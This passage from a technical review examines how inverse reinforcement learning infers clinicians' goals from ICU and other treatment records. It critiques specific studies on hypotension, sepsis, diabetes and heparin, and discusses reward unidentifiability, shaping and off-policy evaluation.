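Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used the MIMIC-III records of 16,502 patients, divided into half-hour steps. They sorted the doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, giving 25 possible actions.

They wanted a reward that a doctor could read and criticise. The intensivists they interviewed tended to think in ranges, such as acceptable or worrying blood pressure, so the researchers built the reward from ranges. They chose five measurements with clinicians' advice: blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and lactate (which often rises when tissues lack oxygen). The algorithm splits each measurement into low, medium and high, sets the boundaries itself, and gives a reward to each of the $3^5=243$ combinations. A penalty on the size of the rewards pushes the unimportant ones towards zero, and only about 73 combinations kept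 a reward worth interpreting.

The method is a version of adversarial IRL that starts from a policy trained by plain imitation. On patients withheld from training, the policies matched clinicians' decisions as follows:

| Policy | Action matching |
|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 73.7% |
| Adversarial IRL with a neural-network reward | 71.1% |
| Adversarial IRL with the readable reward | 64.4% |

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez consider the loss of accuracy from making the policies readable small, at about one decision in 15. When the policies were wrong, they usually chose a neighbouring dose level. But most of the errors were at high doses, where the potential harm from vasopressors matters most. The researchers suspect that five measurements are too few to explain what doctors do in extreme cases.

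They then showed the readable reward to a practising intensivist. He agreed with its main trend, since doctors give these treatments hoping to raise blood pressure and urine output. The boundary for low urine output matched the level at which he would act. The boundary for low blood pressure, about 47, was lower than he expected, but he thought it might make sense because a doctor could act at 55 to keep it from falling to 47. He disagreed with some of the intermediate rewards, in which abnormal creatinine counted for more than abnormal blood pressure. Fluids and vasopressors have little effect on creatinine, so doctors are unlikely to be targeting it with them.

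The parts he rejected were also the unstable ones. When the researchers repeated the training, the combinations with extreme rewards stayed much the same, while the order of the intermediate ones changed. This suggests that repeated runs could help to filter out artefacts. But the stable part matches what any intensivist already knows, such as that low blood pressure, little urine and a racing heart are a bad combination. A designer needs help with the intermediate cases, where one measurement improves at the expense of another.

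The intensivist's approval is also fairly weak evidence, because he saw the learned boundaries before he judged them. He would have accepted a boundary of 55 immediately, but he also accepted one of 47 after some thought. Rankings of the combinations by several intensivists who hadn't seen the algorithm's answer would be more convincing.

### Rewards for what happens next

A table with a cell for every combination of measurements quickly becomes too large to manage. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez extracted 18 changing measurements for each patient, and a reward that used them all would need 387 million cells. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) criticises the five-measurement limit and replaces the table with a *generalized additive model*, which adds up a separate curve for each measurement. A curve can peak in the middle, which suits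 temperature, where doctors aim for 36 to 38 degrees. The older linear rewards can only favour higher or lower temperatures. However, the added curves can't interact, so low blood pressure lowers the reward by the same amount whether or not the patient is producing urine.

Chang and colleagues also apply the reward to the patient's predicted next state instead of the present one. A doctor who starts a vasopressor is thinking about the blood pressure over the next few hours, so they first estimate what would follow from each treatment. A raw comparison would mislead, because doctors give more drugs to sicker patients. To correct for this, they weight each recorded step by

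$$w=\frac{P(a)}{\pi(a\mid h)}$$

where $P(a)$ is how common the treatment is overall and $\pi(a\mid h)$ is the probability that clinicians would give it to a patient with history $h$. Suppose a treatment occurs in 20% of all steps. A patient who had an 80% chance of receiving it gets a weight of 0.25, and one who had a 5% chance gets a weight of 4. The treated group then resembles patients in general. The correction works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and an unrecorded sign like the weak cough in the extubation example would defeat it.

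One study tested its method on a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states, where the researchers could set the true reward. When that reward was nonlinear, the method's policy scored −0.894, close to the simulated expert's −0.883, while linear methods scored between −6.1 and −7.6. However, the researchers used the simulator to predict the next states, so the test skipped the hardest part of working with medical records.

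On hypotension in MIMIC-III, the learned curves agreed with several clinical guidelines, while linear rewards often contradicted them. Yet the competing models all predicted doctors' choices with accuracies between 72.0% and 74.8%. Action matching therefore gives little help in choosing between the two kinds of reward, and the case for the curves depends on their medical plausibility. In 2026, Benac and colleagues returned to hypotension with the newer MIMIC-IV records to examine how missing information might explain decisions that look odd.

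### Sepsis

Doctors also use fluids and vasopressors to treat sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Yu, Ren and Liu (2019), in *Deep inverse reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*, inferred a reward from treatment records that they describe as "presumably optimal". They concluded that two measurements play a vital role: PaO2, the oxygen pressure in arterial blood, and prothrombin time (PT), the time blood takes to clot.

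The method has two stages. The first, called a mini-tree, selects the measurements that matter most for whether patients die. IRL is used only in the second stage, to set the weights. The first stage might select PaO2 and PT even if doctors ignored them, so their selection doesn't show that doctors prioritize them.

In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) developed the approach on 14,012 MIMIC-III patients, of whom 2,032 died. They added standard signs of sepsis to the two measurements and used Bayesian IRL to weight seven combinations. They then trained a policy for each and estimated how many patients would die under it.

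| Changes that the reward counts | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| Organ-failure scores | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| PaO2 and PT | 14.7% |
| Organ-failure scores, blood pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| Organ-failure scores, PaO2 and PT | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, PaO2 and PT | 11.3% |
| All of these | 12.2% |
| *Clinicians' own decisions* | 14.5% |

Yu and Huang don't report the fitted weights, which would describe clinicians' preferences. It is also unclear whether two of the weights are positive or negative. They apply to rises in lactate and clotting time, which are usually bad signs in sepsis, so the published formula gives a higher reward for deterioration unless those weights are negative.

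The policies also treated patients very differently from the clinicians, generally using about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor. The clinicians' most common action was a high dose of both, whereas all seven policies most often used a medium dose of both. If the clinicians were close to optimal and IRL had found their reward, the best policy for that reward should closely resemble their treatment. The difference means that either the clinicians fell far short of their own aims or the inferred rewards are not theirs. Yu and Huang prefer the policies, which they think take fuller account of the patient's condition.

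Their evidence is the lower estimated mortality, but that estimate relies on a curve linking Q-values to deaths in the records. Patients with high Q-values may have been less ill to begin with. If so, the curve would show that healthier patients survive more often, which is no reason to expect smaller doses to save lives.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) derives its reward from written accounts of patients' care instead of from the doses. Learning from comparisons between courses of treatment lets researchers use imperfect records without assuming that every dose was good. However, the result depends on what the people writing the accounts thought worth mentioning.

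### Differences in care between patient groups

IRL could help show whether doctors pursue different aims for different groups of patients. If women and men respond differently to a drug, a doctor with the same aims for both will give them different doses. Someone comparing only the doses could mistake this for a difference in aims.

A 2022 abstract, *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, outlined a plan to infer a reward from sepsis records, derive a policy from it, and look for differences by gender, by race or ethnicity, and before and after new national guidelines. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) describe the project in more detail in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*. They assembled records of 9,306 patient stays from MIMIC-IV and 54,594 patients from Mass General Brigham, a network of 12 hospitals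 in New England. They planned to learn a policy from one group of patients, apply it to another, and measure how far the second group's actual treatment departed from it.

Jeong and colleagues report that a behavioural cloning network predicted dose levels with a score of 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They give no inferred reward and no measured difference between groups, leaving the IRL results and the distance measurements to future work. They also describe rewards and penalties written by hand for death and for very high or low blood pressure, so it isn't clear how much would have been left for IRL to infer.

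Jeong and colleagues plotted average treatment over time. Women tended to receive less vasopressor than men, while fluid doses were similar until late in treatment. Patterns also differed between racial groups. These are simple averages, so body weight or severity of illness could explain some or all of these differences, and Jeong and colleagues say the plots need clinical investigation. The project has not yet produced evidence that doctors' *aims* differ between groups.

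### Diabetes

The earliest study in this group, *An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Medical Records of Diabetes Treatment* (Asoh, Shiro and colleagues, 2013), applied Bayesian IRL to the records of heart patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital. The data contained 801 sequences of roughly monthly visits, 32,198 visits in all. The state was the patient's level of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, classed as normal, medium or severe. The actions were 38 combinations of diabetes drugs. The reward was three numbers, one for each HbA1c level, that had to add up to 1.

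The algorithm gave 0.98 to the medium level and 0.01 to each of the others, with a posterior probability close to 1. Asoh and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, because one would expect doctors to aim for normal blood sugar. They suggest that many patients were already at the medium level when they first came to the hospital, and that keeping them there was the best doctors could hope for.

The likelihood formula may explain this result instead. The denominator usually sums over the possible treatments for the patient's present state, but in Asoh and colleagues' version it sums over all treatments in all states. Their formula therefore treats the patient's HbA1c level as something the doctor chose along with the drugs, so a level can look desirable just because it is common. In these records, 65% of visits were at the medium level.

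A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Assume that all 38 drug combinations are equally good and that only the present reward counts. If the medium level has a reward of 0.98, the formula predicts that this share of visits will be at that level:

$$\frac{e^{0.98}}{e^{0.98}+2e^{0.01}}\approx 0.57$$

This is still below the actual 65%, so the fit keeps improving until the medium level has nearly all the reward. The same assumptions give a log-likelihood for each of the three rewards Asoh and colleagues compared.

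| Level with nearly all the reward | Reported log-likelihood | Calculated from the frequency of the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −159,878 | −161,000 |
| Medium | −143,568 | −146,200 |
| Severe | −162,928 | −161,200 |

The calculation doesn't use which drugs the doctors prescribed, yet it comes within 2% of all three reported figures. The number of visits at the medium level can explain most of that level's advantage, so the result is poor evidence about what the doctors wanted. The near-certain posterior makes this evidence look much stronger than it is.

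The best policy for the learned reward was not very similar to the doctors' own. It gave four kinds of drug to patients at the medium level and only one, a DPP-4 inhibitor, to those at the severe level. This may be partly because Asoh and colleagues added one imaginary case of each outcome to every combination of level and drugs, so a treatment that no severe patient had received would appear to have a one-in-three chance of bringing the patient to the medium level. They suspect that their model was too simple and ignored differences among doctors and patients.

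### Heparin and cancer screening

Heparin prevents blood clots, but too much of it causes bleeding. Doctors monitor it with a clotting test called aPTT, usually aiming for 60 to 100 seconds. In *OMG-RL*, Lim and Lee (2024) inferred a reward for heparin dosing from MIMIC-III, with hourly steps and six dose levels. Their reward is a neural network that takes the patient's measurements and the dose as inputs. They chose this design to avoid deciding in advance which measurements matter, but it leaves no weights or ranges for a doctor to inspect.

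Lim and Lee checked the learned reward against a hand-written reward for keeping aPTT in the target range. The policy's score on the hand-written reward also rose during training, and a policy trained on the hand-written reward did about as well under the learned one. Lim and Lee take this as a sign that aPTT strongly influences doctors' dosing, which is surely true. However, they left aPTT out of the patient's state, so the learned reward can't depend on it directly. A policy that copies competent doctors will tend to keep aPTT in range whether or not its reward is related to aPTT.

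Lim and Lee also varied the number of patients. The policy's score rose from 11.7 with 100 patients to 19.5 with 500, then fell to 12.7 with 1,500. More data should normally help, so they suggest that the quality of the recorded treatment varied. This is plausible, but they report only one score for each size and no spread across repeated runs, so the differences could also be due to chance. *Smart Imitator* handles uneven quality by sorting clinicians' policies into optimal, suboptimal and non-optimal before inferring a reward.

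*Generating Reward Functions using IRL Towards Individualized Cancer Screening* is a rare example from outside the hospital ward. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) applied maximum entropy IRL to 5,694 participants in a national lung screening trial and 4,131 cases from its own breast screening registry. At each examination, the doctor either continued routine screening or ordered a further procedure such as a biopsy. The resulting policies performed about as well as the doctors. They detected 97% to 100% of breast cancer cases, with a false positive rate below 3%. For lung cancer, 2% to 5% of the people the policies selected for a further procedure had cancer, compared with 2% to 6% of those the doctors selected.

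These figures show that the policies work, but they provide little evidence of how doctors weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy. The team also trained the reward as if the patient's cancer status were known at each examination. A doctor who orders a biopsy then appears to know the result already, which may distort the inferred preference.

### How far the findings agree

The intensive care studies all found that clinicians want vital signs in a healthy range. Yu and colleagues found this for ventilation, and both hypotension studies found it for blood pressure. But the researchers decided which measurements could appear in each reward. The readable hypotension reward has no term for oxygen, and the ventilation reward has none for blood pressure, so these two studies could not have reached different conclusions about which matters more. Yu and Huang's sepsis reward includes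 both, but without the weights it can't show which matters more either. Neither hypotension reward penalizes the dose itself, so the studies also provide little evidence of how doctors weigh a higher blood pressure against harm from the drug.

Most of the evidence comes from a single hospital. The ventilation, hypotension, sepsis and heparin rewards all come from MIMIC-III, whose data are from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The diabetes reward comes from one hospital in Tokyo. Only the lung screening reward draws on many sites, because the Mass General Brigham project has not reported a reward. Single-centre data are common in this field. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, found that 65 of 97 machine-learning studies in intensive care used data from a single centre. A model built on such data may not work elsewhere,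 and in a study of preferences, a hospital's own habits and rules can also look like the priorities of clinicians in general.

None of these studies reports using an inferred reward in patient care. Yu and Huang planned further validation before looking for clinical applications, and Lim and Lee call for tests on broader groups of patients. The nearest thing to a practical effect is that the intensivist who read the hypotension reward said it made him more confident about choosing a reward for reinforcement learning.

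## Can treatment records single out one reward, and how is a recovered reward checked?

Treatment records usually can't single out one reward, because a different reward would fit them equally well. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A reward that is equal everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, rescaling a reward leaves behaviour unchanged, and the same behaviour can be optimal under two quite different rewards. More records of the same kind don't help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data.

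### Changes to the reward that leave treatment the same

If the steps go on forever, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the expected return of every policy by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so their ranking stays the same. But a hospital stay ends, and treatment affects when. If the analyst stops adding the 1 at discharge, the return rises more for policies that keep patients in hospital longer, and a different policy may become the best one. The ranking is sure to stay the same only if the analyst keeps adding the constant after discharge.

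Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, which doesn't change the ranking either. If clinicians always choose the best treatment, the scale of the reward therefore can't be inferred from their choices. Under Boltzmann rationality the scale depends on β, which van der Laan and colleagues set to 1.

The least obvious change is *potential-based shaping*:

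$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The reward here can depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on the present state and treatment. The *potential* Φ is any function that gives each patient state a number and is zero once the stay is over. Adversarial IRL uses the same kind of term, and over a whole stay everything cancels except $-\Phi$ of the first state. The Q-values therefore become

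$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

The Q-values of all treatments for a given patient fall by the same amount, so the best treatment remains the best. Boltzmann probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values, so they don't change either.

### A clinician who cares only about survival

Suppose a patient has either low or normal blood pressure, and a doctor decides whether to give a vasopressor. If the pressure is low, the patient has an 80% chance of returning to normal pressure with the drug and 50% without it, and patients who don't recover die. Once the pressure is normal, 90% of patients leave hospital alive without the drug and 80% with it, because it can do harm. The doctor cares only about survival, which is worth 10 points, and doesn't discount future rewards.

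For normal pressure, the Q-values are 9 without the drug and 8 with it. For low pressure, they are $0.8\times9=7.2$ with the drug and $0.5\times9=4.5$ without it. The doctor should give the drug when pressure is low and withhold it when pressure is normal.

Now let Φ be 5 for normal pressure and 0 for low pressure.

| Event | Survival reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure returns to normal | 0 | 5 |
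| Patient dies with low pressure | 0 | 0 |
| Patient with normal pressure leaves alive | 10 | 5 |
| Patient with normal pressure dies | 0 | −5 |

Under the shaped reward, the Q-values for normal pressure are 4 without the drug and 3 with it. For low pressure they are still 7.2 and 4.5, since $0.8\times(5+4)=7.2$. The differences between treatments are still 1 and 2.7, so both rewards predict the same decision probabilities. But anyone who read the shaped reward as a list of priorities would conclude that the doctor values normal blood pressure as much as leaving hospital alive. With a Φ of −5 for normal pressure, the doctor would seem to dislike blood pressure recovering.

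Some published rewards are close to pure shaping. The sepsis rewards of Yu and Huang count hour-to-hour changes in measurements such as blood pressure, and limit how much one large change can add. Without that limit, and with γ close to 1, the changes over a stay would add up to the last blood pressure minus the first. The weight on blood pressure would then reflect only how much clinicians cared about the final reading.

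### How much the records leave open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward that fits a given policy under the maximum causal entropy model:

$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,E_{s'}\left[v(s')\right]$$

The analyst can choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. For each choice, the formula gives exactly one reward that produces the recorded policy π, and $v$ is that reward's value function. Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the log-probability reward of van der Laan and colleagues.

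The diabetes study from Tokyo had three blood sugar levels and 38 drug combinations, so a reward for each level and combination would have 114 entries. The probabilities of the 38 combinations must add up to 1 at each level, so even perfect records contain only 37 independent numbers per level, or 111 in all. This leaves three numbers in the reward undetermined, one for each blood sugar level, and the purpose of the study was to estimate how much doctors valued those levels.

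If the reward can depend on the next state, even more rewards fit the records. Skalse and colleagues showed that the analyst can then also move points between the possible results of a treatment, as long as the average stays the same. When the doctor in the example gives the drug for low pressure, the analyst could subtract 5 points if the pressure recovers and add 20 if the patient dies. The average change is $0.8\times(-5)+0.2\times20=0$, so the new reward fits the records as well as the old one, although it awards 20 points for a death.

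If clinicians always choose the best treatment, the records don't show how much worse the rejected treatments are. When clinicians occasionally choose the second-best treatment, the frequency of those choices shows how large the gap is, but only if their lapses follow the formula the method assumes.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Many clinical studies assume that the reward depends only on the patient's state. In the example, each outcome would then have one value, whatever the patient's condition beforehand. This assumption rules out the shaped reward, under which death scores 0 after low pressure and −5 after normal pressure.

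If β is known, the doctor's choices then determine the reward up to a constant. For patients with normal pressure, withholding the drug raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points and the Q-value by 1, so survival must be worth 10 more than death. For patients with low pressure, the drug raises the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points and the Q-value by 2.7, so recovery must be worth 9 more than death. Recovered patients have a 90% chance of surviving, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so blood pressure itself adds no reward.

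However, this result holds only if the doctor's reward really depends on the state alone. Suppose the doctor also subtracts 1 from the reward for each use of the drug, because of its side effects. The differences in Q-values are then 2 for normal pressure and 1.7 for low pressure. An analyst who still assumes a state-only reward will conclude that survival is worth 20 and that a return to normal pressure is worth −12.3. This reward fits the doctor's choices perfectly, so the analyst needs medical common sense to see that it is absurd. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's readable hypotension reward also depends only on the state, even though doctors worry about the drug's harms.

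With more treatments, the assumption that the reward depends only on the patient's state becomes testable. Cao and colleagues point out that a state-only reward must satisfy one equation for each combination of state and treatment but has only one unknown per state. If clinicians also care about the treatments themselves, usually no state-only reward will satisfy all the equations. A poor fit would therefore suggest that the assumption is wrong, although errors in the transition model could also cause it.

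Economists often fix part of the reward by convention, which is called *normalisation*. They usually set the reward for a reference action to zero in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this by fixing the average reward under a reference policy. In the example, if the analyst sets the reward for withholding the drug to zero, the reward for giving it is 2.7 when blood pressure is low and −1 when it is normal, and survival itself has no reward. These rewards are unique and reproduce the doctor's choices, but they imply that the doctor values giving vasopressors to patients with low blood pressure for its own sake. As with Kang and colleagues' method, the convention reveals preferences only if the reference action is neutral.

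The structure of the problem can also help single out one reward. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied models in which the outcome of each action is certain, the number of steps is known, and every state can be reached from every other. If there are enough steps, the choices determine the reward up to a constant unless the states follow one another in a fixed cycle. An option to stay in the same state is enough to break such a cycle, so Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stay where it is.

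In an example from Kim and colleagues, the next state is random whatever the decision-maker does, so someone who values one state 10 points above the rest behaves exactly like someone who values all states equally. Similarly, if a treatment has no effect on an outcome, doctors' use of it can't reveal how much they value that outcome. Kim and colleagues also report the main result from economics, that the reward is not identifiable if the problem has no fixed end and chance can take the decision-maker from any state to any other. Intensive care is closer to this case than to a maze, because patients are less predictable.

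Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to uncertain outcomes. One of their sufficient conditions is that every state has at least as many treatments with independent effects as it has possible next states. The hypotension study had 25 combinations of doses and 243 combinations of measurements, so it could easily fail this condition. If it does, the condition no longer guarantees that the records single out one reward, though they still might.

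### Using the reward in another hospital

Equivalent rewards give the same predictions of what the same clinicians will do under the same conditions. But Cao and colleagues stress that predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires knowing the rewards people actually face, a point they trace to the economist Robert Lucas.

Suppose a second hospital in the example has patients with weaker hearts, and only 50% of those with low pressure recover with the drug, compared with 60% without it. A doctor who cares about survival would withhold the drug, because the Q-values are 4.5 with it and 5.4 without. The shaped reward in the table gives the same answer, because it assigns points to events, and only the frequency of those events changes between hospitals.

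But algorithms such as AVRIL estimate one reward for each state and treatment. For low pressure, the shaped reward at the first hospital averages 4 points with the drug ($0.8\times5$) and 2.5 without it. If a designer uses these averages at the second hospital, the Q-values become $4+0.5\times4=6$ with the drug and $2.5+0.6\times4=4.9$ without it. The recommender will give the drug, and 50% of patients with low pressure will die, compared with 40% without the drug. The error arises because the averages include the first hospital's recovery rates, and that hospital's records could not have revealed it.

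Skalse and colleagues proved a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever the second environment's transition probabilities differ from the first's, the average reward could take any value.

The difference between hospitals becomes useful if researchers have records from both. Let $d$ be the doctors' direct liking for the drug and $v$ the value of recovery. The gap between the Q-values for low pressure is then

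$$d+0.3v=2.7 \quad\text{(first hospital)}, \qquad d-0.1v=-0.9 \quad\text{(second hospital)}$$

The solution is $v=9$ and $d=0$, so the doctors value the drug only for what it achieves. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments are generally enough to determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the two sets of records still can't determine the reward if an analyst can shape it one way for the first environment and another way for the second, and get the same function both times.

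A small difference between hospitals is not much use in practice because it makes the estimate of $v$ too sensitive to error. If the drug raised the chance of recovery by 28 points at the second hospital instead of lowering it by 10, an error of 0.1 in one estimated gap would change $v$ by 5, compared with 0.25 in the original example. The method also requires doctors at both hospitals to have the same preferences. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies experts who share a reward but differ in environments and discount factors. Comparing a single unit before and after it acquires new equipment may be more convincing than comparing two hospitals, since many of the staff are the same.

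In theory, two groups of doctors with the same reward but different discount factors could serve the same purpose. But researchers would have to know those discount factors, and van der Laan and colleagues note that choices don't reveal them without further assumptions.

### What a prior does about the ambiguity

Bayesian IRL returns a posterior even when several rewards fit the records equally well. Equivalent rewards have the same likelihood, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities remains the ratio the analyst chose in the prior, however many decisions the records contain.

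For example, suppose the analyst gives each of the four entries in the earlier table a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. This prior favours several moderate entries over one large one, so it makes the shaped reward about 1.6 times as probable as the survival reward. A prior with a sharp peak at zero favours rewards with few nonzero entries, and can make the survival reward 2.7 times as probable as the shaped one. So whether the doctor seems to care about blood pressure depends on which of these two conventional priors the analyst chooses.

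A wide prior spreads the posterior over the equivalent rewards, so readers can see that the records don't single out one of them, while a narrow prior hides this ambiguity. A simple check is to repeat the analysis with a different prior and see which conclusions change.

A reward formula with a few weighted terms works like a very strict prior. It rules out most shaped versions of the reward, because most potentials can't be written with those terms. The weights can then look precise partly because of the designer's choice of terms. The near-tie between learned and equal weights in the ventilation study suggests that even a strict formula may leave some ambiguity.

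Reading individual weights as priorities is therefore risky. Researchers can more safely report quantities that are the same for all equivalent rewards, such as how strongly clinicians favour one treatment over another for a given kind of patient, or how two policies compare by the clinicians' own standards.

### Predicting the clinicians' decisions

Action matching is the most common check, but it can't distinguish between equivalent rewards because they lead to the same policy and so get the same score. For example, the survival reward and the shaped reward would match the doctor's decisions equally often, no matter how many patients were included.

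A high score may also have little to do with the reward. When treatment rarely changes, as with ventilation, a policy can score well by leaving it unchanged. A low score doesn't prove the reward is wrong, either. With β at 1, the doctor in the example withholds the drug from patients with normal pressure only 73% of the time, so a policy based on exactly the right reward would match 73% of those decisions. Likelihood is a better measure because it also reflects how well the model predicts how often clinicians depart from their usual choice.

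The test is more informative when conditions change, because rewards that fitted the old records equally well may then make different predictions. A researcher could infer a reward from one period, update the transition model after a new treatment or protocol arrives, and predict what clinicians will do next. Accurate predictions would be evidence that the reward includes something about the clinicians' aims, though researchers would have to rule out a change in those aims.

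A stricter version of action matching trains a new policy on the recovered reward, as Chan and van der Schaar did with AVRIL. But the shaped reward would pass this test too. A failure is also hard to interpret, because it may come from the reward, the transition model or the algorithm that trained the new policy.

### Simulators and distances between rewards

Simulation is the only check that compares the recovered reward with a known right answer. Researchers choose a reward, generate decisions from it in a simulator and see whether the algorithm recovers it. Chang and colleagues did this with their sepsis simulator.

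As in the tests of the Bayesian methods, simulated clinicians usually follow the decision rule that the algorithm assumes. They also see only what the algorithm sees, so success in these tests is weak evidence that a method works on hospital records. Researchers could make the tests harder by hiding a measurement from the algorithm, such as the strength of the patient's cough, or by having the simulated clinicians follow habits. They could also change how the simulated patients respond to treatment after the algorithm has learned the reward, and check whether the reward still leads to good decisions.

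Researchers also need a way to score the recovered reward. Comparing rewards directly would count the shaped reward as badly wrong, although it leads to the same treatment. Comparing returns would miss errors in the reward that do not matter in that simulator. Distances such as EPIC and STARC ignore harmless differences by removing the effects of shaping and putting both rewards on a common scale before measuring how far apart they are.

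One way to remove shaping is to replace each reward by its *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each treatment is than the one a fixed reference policy would choose. If the reference policy gives the drug only for low pressure, then under the survival reward, withholding the drug for low pressure has an advantage of −2.7, and giving it for normal pressure has an advantage of −1. The distance between two rewards is the distance between their pairs of advantages after each pair is scaled to length 1, so it ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for exactly opposed ones. The shaped reward has the same advantages as the survival reward, so the distance between them is 0. For the doctor whose reward subtracts 1 for each use of the drug, the advantages are −1.7 and −2, which puts that reward at a distance of 0.51 from the survival reward.

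Such a distance can show whether two recovered rewards really disagree, for example when they come from different priors, different halves of the records or different hospitals. It can't show whether either reward is right, because the true reward is unknown in hospital data. Whether two rewards disagree also depends on the transition model, so a difference that is harmless in one hospital may matter in another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) quantifies how much ambiguity remains under each of the common models of behaviour.

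### Asking clinicians

Clinicians can judge whether a recovered reward makes sense, as an intensivist did for the hypotension reward. This can expose gross errors, such as a reward of −12.3 for normal blood pressure. It is less useful for choosing between plausible rewards. The doctor in the example cared only about survival, but an intensivist shown the table might well prefer the shaped reward, which also gives credit for restoring blood pressure.

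The intensivist had also seen the algorithm's answer before he judged it, and such answers can sway doctors. In *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care physicians to make treatment decisions about six written cases with AI information. Their decisions moved towards the AI's advice, but the quality of those decisions did not change significantly. A reviewer judging a reward rather than choosing a treatment may be swayed in the same way.

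Rankings that clinicians make before they see the reward avoid this problem. These stated preferences can also supply information that treatment records lack. Skalse and colleagues analysed what researchers could learn from unlimited comparisons between courses of events, assuming that people make mistakes more often when two courses are close in value. Comparisons of complete courses would rule out the reward that gave 20 points for a death, but not the shaped reward, because a patient whose pressure recovers before death scores $5-5=0$ under it, the same as a patient who dies with low pressure.

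Having doctors compare short fragments would show whether the survival reward or the shaped reward matches their preferences, because a return to normal blood pressure, considered on its own, earns 0 under the survival reward and 5 under the shaped reward. However, doctors would have to judge the recovery while ignoring everything that might follow from it. Most doctors value normal blood pressure largely because of what follows, so their answers might reflect those consequences anyway.

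Choice experiments like those on intensive care admission and life support are better suited to comparing final outcomes. To compare their results with an inferred reward, researchers would have to convert both into the same quantity, such as how many days on a ventilator clinicians would accept to avoid one reintubation. Raw weights could differ because of shaping or scale even if the preferences were the same. If the converted results still differed, either method could be wrong.

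### Off-policy evaluation

Researchers also test the policy that a reward leads to. *Off-policy evaluation* uses existing records to estimate how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody followed. A good result would suggest that the reward is useful for choosing treatments, but it wouldn't show that the reward describes clinicians' preferences, because a policy could save lives even if its reward differed from what the clinicians wanted.

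The simplest method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the new policy. With $G_i$ as the total discounted reward for patient $i$, the estimate for $n$ patients is

$$\hat J(\pi_{\text{new}})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{clin}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)G_i$$

where $\pi_{\text{clin}}$ is the clinicians' policy. If the new policy always recommends one particular treatment, a single disagreement gives the patient a weight of zero.

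Long stays make this a severe problem. If clinicians follow the new policy's recommendation 90% of the time, the chance that they follow it for all 72 hourly decisions in a three-day stay is $0.9^{72}$, or about 0.05%. Of the 14,012 sepsis patients whom Yu and Huang studied, about seven would count, each with a weight of nearly 2,000. One more death among the seven would raise the estimated mortality by about 14 percentage points.

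*Doubly robust* methods start from a model's prediction of the outcome and use the weighted records to correct it. This makes the estimate more stable, but where few patients received the recommended treatment, the estimate relies mostly on the model. Yu and Huang found that importance sampling had the highest variance of the methods they compared, and they proposed an estimator with lower variance. According to their analysis, the upper limit on its bias grows in proportion to the length of the stay, so its estimates may be more stable but systematically wrong.

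Ambiguity about the reward can also affect Yu and Huang's mortality estimates. They don't state which of their seven rewards defines the curve that converts Q-values into mortality. If they scored each policy under its own reward, the estimates would depend on the rewards' scales, which treatment decisions alone don't determine. The intervals of about half a percentage point around each estimate don't account for this dependence.

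Roggeveen and colleagues warn that estimates can have extreme bias and variance when clinicians rarely took the recommended action. Using death as the only outcome worsens the problem. Their ventilator study restricted the learned policies to small steps from the current settings, mainly for safety. This should also make the policies easier to evaluate, but it excludes the large departures from usual care that would be most interesting to test.

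Researchers could also repeat that team's test under different reward weightings, using rewards drawn from a Bayesian posterior. Shaping would not affect the comparison between policies, because it changes all their returns by the same amount as long as the starting patients are the same. If the policies' ranking changed from one sampled reward to another, the uncertainty about the reward would matter for treatment.

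None of these methods corrects for reasons missing from the records, such as a strong cough or a move to comfort care. If doctors stop vasopressors early only in patients who look well in ways nobody records, a policy that stops them early in everyone may get an excellent score.

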